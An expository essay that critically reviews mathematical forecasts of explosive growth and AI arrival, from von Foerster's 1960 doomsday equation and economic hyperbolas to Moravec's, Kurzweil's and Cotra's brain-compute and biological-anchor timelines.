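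### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Ordinary compound growth never reaches infinity. If a population *N* grows at a constant rate *r*, then:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*

The solution is the exponential curve *N* = *N*₀e^(*rt*), where *N*₀ is the starting size. At 1% growth a year, the population doubles about every 70 years, whether it has a thousand members or a billion. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on any given date.

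Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises with size, so that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate:

d*N*/d*t* = *kN*²

To solve this, divide both sides by *N*²:

(1/*N*²) d*N*/d*t* = *k*

The left side is the speed at which 1/*N* falls. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *k*, every year:

1/*N* = 1/*N*₀ − *kt*

Anything that falls steadily reaches zero, and when 1/*N* reaches zero, *N* is infinite. This happens at time *T* = 1/(*kN*₀). Turning the equation over gives the hyperbola:

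*N* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*))

A population growing at a constant 2% a year grows less than threefold in fifty years. If it starts at the same rate but follows the hyperbola, the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the population becomes infinite after fifty years. Doubling times halve in the same way in Chalmers's example of AIs that speed up their own computers.

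The growth rate doesn't have to rise in exact proportion to size for a curve to reach infinity at a finite date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette use a general version in which d*N*/d*t* is proportional to *N* raised to the power 1 + *b*. Any *b* above zero produces an infinity, after a time equal to 1 divided by the product of *b* and the initial growth rate. With 2% initial growth, this takes fifty years if *b* = 1 and five hundred if *b* = 0.1. A forecaster therefore has to know *b* quite precisely, but must estimate it from the same data used to forecast the date.

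### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this kind of curve to world population. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different because they communicate. They argued that a larger population can form larger coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people would then mean better technology and lower death rates, and so faster growth.

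They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best-fitting curve by least squares:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

An exponent of exactly 1 would make this the *kN*² hyperbola. The curve missed the estimates by about 7% on average, a close fit for three fitted numbers over nearly two thousand years. It does worse when extended further back, placing the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

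On this curve, the population doubles in about half the time remaining before it reaches infinity. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its general formula gives 0.503.) Demographers pointed out that a human population can't double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The curve passes that limit about eighteen months before its end date.

The date had a stated error of 5.5 years either way, giving a range of 2021 to 2032. The exact day was a joke. According to a *Science* article quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the middle of the range and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday. The error range was serious, but it shows only how closely the data fix the curve if the curve is right. It doesn't account for the chance that growth will stop following the curve,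 as it later did.

The table compares the formula with the approximate population at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

By the middle of 2025 the formula gives 131 billion.

### When the fit failed

Accounts of when the equation failed differ by about three decades. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the failure to the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates it to the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told *Newsweek* that the equation's accuracy began to decline only around 1993 (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

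All of these dates are defensible, because the growth rate fell below the formula's long before the total population did. In the 1960s the population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than the formula required, so it moved ahead of the forecast. The growth rate then began to fall while the formula's kept rising. By 1980 the formula required 2.1% a year, but actual growth was about 1.8%. The population lost its lead slowly and was still slightly ahead about halfway to doomsday, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. Judged by the totals alone, the forecast would have seemed to be doing well for more than a decade after the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

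In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". It did fail, but its totals were more accurate, and for longer, than he expected.

The main reason for the failure is that people had fewer children. Women had five on average in 1960 and now have about 2.2, according to the mathematician Sarah Hart. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) says that the population doubled from two to four billion in 48 years and took another 48 to reach eight billion in 2022. Equal doubling times are a sign of exponential growth, and growth has since been slower than exponential. Current projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion late this century.

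The biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that this would require halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate has since halved, and family size is close to their target, although no central mechanism caused this.

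### What the fitted date was worth

Newer data give almost the same date for an infinite population. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots 1/*N*, where *N* is the population, against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling to zero. The data from 1700 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the points bend away from it.

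Before 1700, though, the data follow a much slower curve that reaches infinity in the year 3130. Von Foerster and his colleagues had said that Elizabeth I could have used their formula to predict doomsday to within 110 years. A forecaster using Yakovenko's data and method a century after her would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve.

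Yakovenko's replacement for the infinity is less convincing. He rounds off the hyperbola so that the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. The actual population had already reached about 8.3 billion by October 2026, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), though that is a United Nations figure and Yakovenko fitted slightly lower ones from the World Bank. His formula also forces the peak to fall in the year when the original hyperbola reached infinity, although nothing about birth rates requires the two to coincide.

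### A forecast or a warning

When the date arrived, most of the discussion was about what von Foerster had meant by it. In a commentary in *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall treated the equation as a failed forecast that showed the danger of extrapolating from exceptional times. Luis Rocha, who had discussed von Foerster's paper with him, replied in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that a system will keep behaving as it has, and to persuade people to control population growth themselves.

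The archives don't settle whether the article was meant as a joke. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that an early draft had humanity "choke" to death, which the authors changed to the funnier "squeezed". But von Foerster defended the article earnestly in print. He wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke.

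The paper's subtitle supports Rocha, because it says the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two thousand years. That condition failed, so the forecast was never strictly wrong, but it was not much use for predicting what would happen, which depended almost entirely on whether the condition would hold.

### Economic output

World output has accelerated more sharply than population, because both population and income per person have risen. *A Compact Mathematical Model* fits world gross domestic product from the year 1 to 1973 with a quadratic hyperbola, in which output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*)². Output quadruples each time the time left until *T* halves, whereas in a simple hyperbola it would double.

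Johansen and Sornette fitted growth curves to population and economic data, and found that the curves reach infinity in 2052, give or take ten years. They took that date as the centre of a change to a new regime, and didn't expect anything to become infinite. They noted that population growth had peaked around 1970, about eighty years before that date, and concluded that the change had already begun.

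The same population history can support dates twenty years apart. Yakovenko reports that when Johansen and Sornette fitted population curves that reach infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. Given the scatter in the data, he considers all three consistent with a simple hyperbola. A later date can largely make up for a steeper curve.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, allows for chance. Roodman fitted a model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, growth in each period has a systematic part, which depends on the size of the economy, and a random part, which covers everything else, including wars, plagues and inventions. Because of the random part, each run of the model takes a different path. Running it many times gave Roodman a distribution of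 dates at which output reaches infinity, with a median of 2047.

That is also the median year for HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the match is a coincidence. Roodman's model contains no information about AI, and it projects when output becomes infinite. He took the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than economists usually assume, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that production can use up, the modeled economy could also collapse.

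The economy has fallen well behind a quadratic hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047. On such a curve, the growth rate equals 2 divided by the number of years left, so growth in 2026 would have to be almost 10%, about three times the actual rate. An economy growing at 3% would be on a quadratic hyperbola that reaches infinity around 2093. Roodman's model isn't exactly this curve, and its random shocks allow an economy to catch up, but the gap is large.

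### Growth in steps

The economist Robin Hanson fitted a similar history without any infinity. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he described two million years of world output as a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last. In the hunting era output doubled every 224,000 years, in the farming era every 909 years, and in the industrial era it tends towards doubling every 6.3 years. (The world economy hasn't reached that last rate, because Hanson's model treats the present as a mixture of farming and industry.)

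Each change of mode multiplied the growth rate by between 140 and 250. Another change on that scale would make the economy double every couple of weeks. Hanson noted that output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each completed mode, and suggested from this that a new one might begin within about a century. He called the evidence weak, and it is, because it comes from two transitions. The model also doesn't explain why a third should happen.

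Hanson's steps and Roodman's smooth hyperbola are hard to tell apart in the historical record. If growth followed the hyperbola, it should already be speeding up, so fifty years without acceleration are evidence against Roodman's curve. But in Hanson's model, growth normally stays steady until the next mode begins, so his forecast is harder to refute and less informative about timing.

### Turning points in history

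Another group of forecasts uses a list of turning points instead of output. The Snooks–Panov series is named after the economic historian Graeme Snooks and the physicist Alexander Panov, who separately noticed that the major phases of life and human history have become shorter. Panov listed about twenty phases, from the origin of life some four billion years ago to the late twentieth century, and found that each was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before.

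Phases that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total, just as the halving doublings do. If *T* is the end date and *D* the time from the first turning point to the end, then turning point number *n* falls at:

*t*ₙ = *T* − *D*/2.67ⁿ

With *D* at four billion years, the time left before the end shrinks to one year after about 23 steps. After that, new revolutions would have to occur every few months and then every few days.

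Panov's fit put the limit at about 2004, with a margin of fifteen years. The sociologist Andrey Korotayev fitted the same list again in 2018 and got 2027. Akop Nazaretyan, who wrote widely about the series, placed the limit around the middle of the century, the date people usually quote. That date gives the forecast more time to come true, but it doesn't follow from Panov's calculation.

A bigger problem is the choice of milestones. People remember recent events in more detail, so a historian might list several revolutions from the past few centuries and only one from a stretch of half a billion years. A list with roughly equal numbers of milestones from the past hundred years, the past thousand, the past ten thousand and so on will converge on the present, whenever someone makes it. Panov published in 2005 and found a limit of 2004. Kurzweil's chart of accelerating milestones has the same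 weakness, although his predicted dates rest mainly on exponential trends in computing.

The early figures in the economic series are rough estimates, since no one counted the world's population or measured its output in the year 1. Researchers typically estimate ancient output by multiplying a rough population figure by an income close to subsistence, so for most of history the population and output curves contain nearly the same information. In a 2020 essay, Ben Garfinkel argued that the early figures are too unreliable to distinguish a steady hyperbola from a few separate bursts of growth. The case for acceleration over the whole of history is still strong, because the difference between farming and industrial growth rates is larger than any plausible error. But the early data are not accurate enough to determine the exact shape of the curve, which is necessary to calculate a date.

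### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), a draft of his 2021 article of the same name, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the present economy. He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Cheaper computing isn't enough to cause one, because people also need food, energy and materials. Whether a singularity happens depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs to production.

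Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, human labour remains a bottleneck and fast progress in computing eventually stops mattering to overall growth. If it is above one, information capital, meaning computers and software, accounts for a growing share of production. Since the economy can produce this capital, growth adds more of it, which speeds up growth further. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth remained ordinary for decades and went "off the charts" after about 70 years.

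Nordhaus derived tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of these tests and adds other indicators, for a total of twelve.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
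| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive, singularity around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, more than 100 years away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Hidden productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford researchers rated two of their indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The "strong" rating is weaker than it sounds because they compare each indicator with what its earlier behaviour would predict if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A share that was already rising, as capital's share of income was before modern AI, can therefore earn the top rating by continuing to rise as before.

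They also dropped the test that compares capital with output, because they think a highly automated economy could get ever more output from each unit of capital. If they are right, one of Nordhaus's four unfavourable results is weak evidence either way.

The productivity figures are in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in February an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford lab, that American productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He took this as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the gains came with falling working hours, whereas output growth led the 1990s boom. Brynjolfsson's own lab rated productivity growth neutral in July. Even 2.7% is far below the growth Nordhaus had in mind.

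His dates, however, deserve little confidence. He assumed that capital's share would keep rising by about half a percentage point a year until it reached 80%, the level at which growth in his simulation passes 20%. But the share doesn't rise at a constant rate in his own model. Raising it from 40% to 80% requires the effective amount of capital per worker to grow about 7,800-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 36-fold if it is 2. Nordhaus found that the data can't reliably distinguish the elasticity from 1, where the share wouldn't rise at all. AI that could do most jobs would raise the elasticity, and that change would be hard to predict from past data.

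So his tests are better at showing whether an economic explosion has begun than at forecasting one. As of 2026, they indicate that none has begun.

### Could AI restart the feedback?

The hyperbola had a plausible mechanism. More people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food and wealth, and for most of history more wealth meant more surviving children. The last step stopped holding in the twentieth century, when richer people began to have smaller families. Wealth kept growing but no longer produced people, and therefore researchers, at an increasing rate.

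*1960*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), describes this as the cancellation of a singularity and suggests how it might return. If AI can do research, money can buy researchers directly. Wealth would pay for computers, the computers would produce ideas, and the ideas would produce more wealth, without the wait for new human researchers to grow up. Solomonoff's equations describe a similar loop within computer science.

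This is a good reply to the argument that falling birth rates have ruled out explosive growth, and it also weakens the common objection about physical limits. Human population growth slowed because people chose smaller families, long before they ran out of space, and that would not happen with machines. Physical limits may also be a long way off. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

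But the feedback loop works only if AI can do nearly all the work of research, including running experiments and building the equipment. If people remain essential for even a modest part, that part will limit how fast research can go, for the same reason that an elasticity below one prevents Nordhaus's singularity. New ideas may also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, which could cancel the benefit of having more researchers.

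The reply does not support the dates either. The infinities in 2026, 2047 and 2052 come from constants that describe how quickly human societies turned food and wealth into people and ideas. A loop that runs through AI would have different constants and would start only when the machines were good enough. Estimating that starting date requires evidence about computers and AI, which the historical curves leave out.

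## Computing power measured against the brain

Several forecasters have used the human brain, the one proven example of general intelligence, as a benchmark for machines. They estimate how much computing the brain does, project the price of computing, and find the year when an affordable machine could do as much. Bostrom used this method in 1998, but the best-known versions come from Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra.

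Suppose the brain does *B* operations a second, an affordable computer does *C*, and computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years. Then:

waiting time = *d* × log₂(*B*/*C*)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to close the gap. If the brain is a million times more powerful than the computer, it takes about twenty doublings, or twenty years at one doubling a year and forty at one every two years. If the brain is ten times more powerful than estimated, only about 3.3 more doublings are needed. The date therefore depends much more on the rate of progress than on *B*, even though estimates of *B* differ by a factor of millions.

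### Moravec's retina

Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and knew how badly computers could see. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. A human retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each one, so matching the retina takes:

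1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

Matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling by size gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec checked this assumption against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

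Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already do a few million MIPS in 1998. Moravec doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he asked when the 100 million MIPS he thought sufficient would cost $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS. Reaching 100 million takes 26.6 doublings, which would be complete in 2017 if computing power per dollar doubled every year, in 2030 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2043 if it doubled every two years. Moravec had seen all three rates in the history of computing, and he estimated that it would happen in the 2020s.

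He was about right. By the mid-2020s, a graphics card costing one or two thousand dollars could do roughly 10¹⁴ simple arithmetic operations a second, although these are not quite the same as the instructions he counted.

Moravec's forecast date had also changed little as he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled a first estimate of 10¹² operations a second, in 1974. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, got 10¹³, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger, and got 10¹⁴, which he expected from a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The later forecast required a hundred times as much computing power per dollar, but this hardly moved the date because computing was getting cheaper faster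 than he had thought.

A forecast near 2050 depends on more than cheap hardware in the 2020s. Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the highest ground, which was movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, or by about 2048. That estimate allows time to develop robots and their software, which the retina calculation leaves out.

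Moravec also used hardware to explain AI's disappointing past. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs began to read print and recognise speech. In the exchange published with the paper (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), Robin Hanson asked whether the field could then speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. AI companies later concentrated computing power in a similar way, and progress did speed up, which is good evidence for Moravec's view.

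### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed a law to explain why the trend Moravec had extended would continue. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of technology provides the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it. Computing had already moved from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

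His 2005 book has a mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let *W* be knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that better computers add to knowledge faster:

*V* = *aW*

d*W*/d*t* = *bV* = *abW*

These equations give ordinary exponential growth. He then added the resources spent on computing, *N*, which also grow exponentially:

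d*W*/d*t* = *abNW*

Now the growth rate, *abN*, itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth. He also considered equations that reach infinity at a finite date, like the population hyperbola, but rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy.

To get dates, he fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

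log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of the brain's regions would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and that simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹. He projected that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2023 and ten billion brains' worth in 2049.

The curve was too steep, since it projected that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reported growth of about 11,200-fold, roughly a twentieth of the growth the curve projected. He also gave a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he had reported in 2001, so the rate of growth had not kept rising. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months from the curve's 2005 value, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain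 in about 2028, five years later than on the curve, and that of ten billion brains in about 2073, 24 years later.

Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded futurists' predictions, explains that the curve misled Kurzweil because he looked at its shape and not at the engineering that produced it. Semiconductor companies were briefly beating their own industry's schedule, and engineers widely expected that to stop.

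### From the hardware to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depends on forecasts for both hardware and software. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2010 and $1,000 machines to do so by 2020, three years earlier than in his own appendix. For the software, he relied on brain scanning. Its resolution was doubling about every year, so he expected effective models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. Engineers would then add the brain's methods to their existing techniques, and computers would match human intelligence by the end of the decade. He expected a computer to pass a Turing test in 2029.

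The supercomputers Kurzweil forecast arrived in 2011, almost on time, but researchers still lack working models of most of the brain, which he had also forecast. The neuroscientist David Linden had objected that Kurzweil confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. AI advanced without these models because developers trained large neural networks that are only loosely based on biology. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is still open and looks much more reasonable than it did in 2005, although he justified the date by expecting the software to come from models of the brain.

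The singularity date depends on total computing power. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, or 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. All human brains together also do about 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will match the whole of humanity.
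4. By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new computers will be a billion times as powerful as humanity.

Kurzweil called the fourth stage the singularity and dated it to 2045. As AI Impacts points out, he gave no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion times the computing power of all humanity. It is unclear why that much would transform the world if matching humanity in the 2030s would not. His formula also puts the fourth stage in 2049.

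Kurzweil replied to doubts about his brain estimate by arguing that errors in it hardly matter. In a panel discussion, he said that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would change the date by nine years, and by a factor of a billion, 26 years (Kurzweil, 2000). This is a good defence against neuroscientists who think the brain does more than he assumed, but it relies on computing power continuing to double at least once a year. If doubling takes sixteen months, a thousandfold error changes the date by about thirteen years and a billionfold error by forty.

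### How his predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil marked 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", a total of 86%. He marked three as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong divided the same material into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them. Their ratings, reported in his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), were much less favorable, and a second group of volunteers rated the statements even lower. Later, 34 volunteers judged 105 of the predictions for 2019.

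| Assessor | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' remaining judgements were mostly "cannot decide", while Kurzweil's were mostly "partially correct". Luu got a score of 7% using a list from Wikipedia, but that list included different predictions.

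Much of the disagreement comes from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also counted predictions as essentially correct if they were likely to come true within a few years, because he had dated them by decade. Each choice is arguable, but he resolved nearly every doubtful case in his own favour.

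The 2019 predictions did worst on virtual reality. Every volunteer who judged it rejected the claim that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The volunteers gave high marks to the prediction that privacy would remain a political issue despite almost unbreakable encryption, which was a far from obvious prediction in 1999.

Armstrong thought even 30% was well above chance, because many of the predictions were specific. That seems fair, but nobody has calculated what score chance would produce, and some predictions were much easier than others. The scores are only indirect evidence about Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045, because most of the predictions concern consumer products. They show that he tends to expect technologies too early and to judge his own record generously. When he wrote in 2024 that the world had "kept on schedule for the Singularity",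 the growth figure he gave was a twentieth of what his formula required.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil mainly calculated when a computer could *run* a mind. But developers must first train a modern AI system, which takes vastly more computation than a second of thought. Moravec suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but he didn't include training in his date.

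As a researcher at Open Philanthropy, Cotra produced a forecast of transformative AI that became the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. She released it with a quantitative model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), and asked people not to share its key graphics widely because there might be errors.

The model measures computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training). Cotra estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, midway between Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. She assumed that a transformative AI system would be less efficient and need about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing,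 notes that the anchors share 90% of the weight, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all of them are much too low.

| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as | Rough FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain uses while growing up | 10²⁴, then adjusted upward | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³⁰–10³³ | 20% |
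| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 10³³–10³⁶ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁶–10³⁹ | 15% |
| Genome | A network needs if it has as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brains used during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors imply | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP a second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra gave this figure little weight because a human baby starts with abilities that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The evolution anchor includes the computation done during that evolution. If the world's animals together did about 10²⁵ FLOP a second for about a billion years, the total is roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP.

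The three horizon anchors rely on measurements of real neural networks, in which bigger networks need more training examples. A network of the size Cotra had in mind might need something like 10¹⁴ examples. The horizon is the time the system has to work before it learns whether it did well, so each example costs 10¹⁶ FLOP for every second of the horizon. Predicting the next word takes about a second, and a research project can take months:

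training computation = 10¹⁶ × horizon in seconds × 10¹⁴

With a one-second horizon this comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, and with a horizon of a million seconds, or about twelve days, 10³⁶.

The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which require the least compute, have a combined weight of 35%. The median must therefore lie about halfway through the medium-horizon range. Cotra's full distribution, which allowed for uncertainty in every input, had a median near 10³⁵ FLOP.

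### A simplified case

Cotra used the rest of the model to estimate when someone could afford this much training. She assumed that computation per dollar would double every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of American economic output.

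The table below uses these assumptions with a single requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, and assumes that better algorithms halve that requirement every two and a half years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020.

| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $62,500 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10³³ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $240 trillion | $32 billion |
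| 2045 | 9.8 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $950 billion | $440 billion |
| 2047 | 5.6 × 10³¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | $315 billion | $470 billion |

Training becomes affordable between 2046 and 2047. Cotra's full model is slower, partly because it limits how far algorithms and hardware can improve. It also uses the whole weighted distribution instead of a single requirement, and calculates the probability that the requirement is within the budget each year. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. People usually round the median to 2050. The probability stays well below 100% because the evolution anchor and the reserved 10% might be out of reach all century.

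If only the algorithms improve faster, so that the computation needed halves every eight months instead of every two and a half years, the date moves from late 2046 to about 2034. A thousandfold change in the requirement itself has less effect, moving the date to 2058 if the requirement is higher and to about 2037 if it is lower.

### Revisions and contradicted inputs

In August 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast earlier, to about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough for the transformation, and this is an easier target than AI that can do most professional work. She had also come to think that training with short horizons might be sufficient, and progress had been faster than she expected. In a 2023 discussion she forecast a different event, guessing that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs by about 2036. More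 recently she has worked on how much AI might speed up AI research, and on yearly forecasts that people can score.

In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander praises the report for predicting that larger training runs would keep producing more capable systems, which many of its critics doubted. But he finds its date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates mostly come from people who expect present methods to fail.

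Of the three assumptions about affordability, events have contradicted the one about algorithms most clearly. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, the figure used in the example above. That is nearly four times as fast as Cotra assumed. The estimate is uncertain, though, and gains in predicting text may not carry over to every skill.

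Hardware prices have fallen at about the rate she expected. Her spending forecast for 2025 was also good, since the most expensive training runs that year cost several hundred million dollars. The slower growth she assumed after 2025 is more doubtful, because the cost of the largest runs had been more than doubling every year.

GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twenty times the unadjusted lifetime figure, and it did not transform the economy, so Cotra was right to adjust that anchor upward. The longer horizons have done less well. Language models can carry out work that takes a person hours, even though developers train them mostly by having them predict the next word and then practise on fairly short tasks. Cotra gave 45% of the weight to the idea that such abilities would need feedback over hours, weeks or years, which would take enormous computing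 power.

### Is hardware enough?

One objection to these forecasts, and to others based on hardware trends, is that AI may still lack an important idea. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

The history of neural networks is a strong counterexample and fits Moravec's account, since the basic idea came decades before the hardware it needed. Kurzweil describes a 1964 visit to Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early network. Rosenblatt told him that stacking many layers would overcome its weaknesses, but he hadn't tried it. Networks with many layers became practical only decades later, after computing had become much cheaper. Its price fell by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016.

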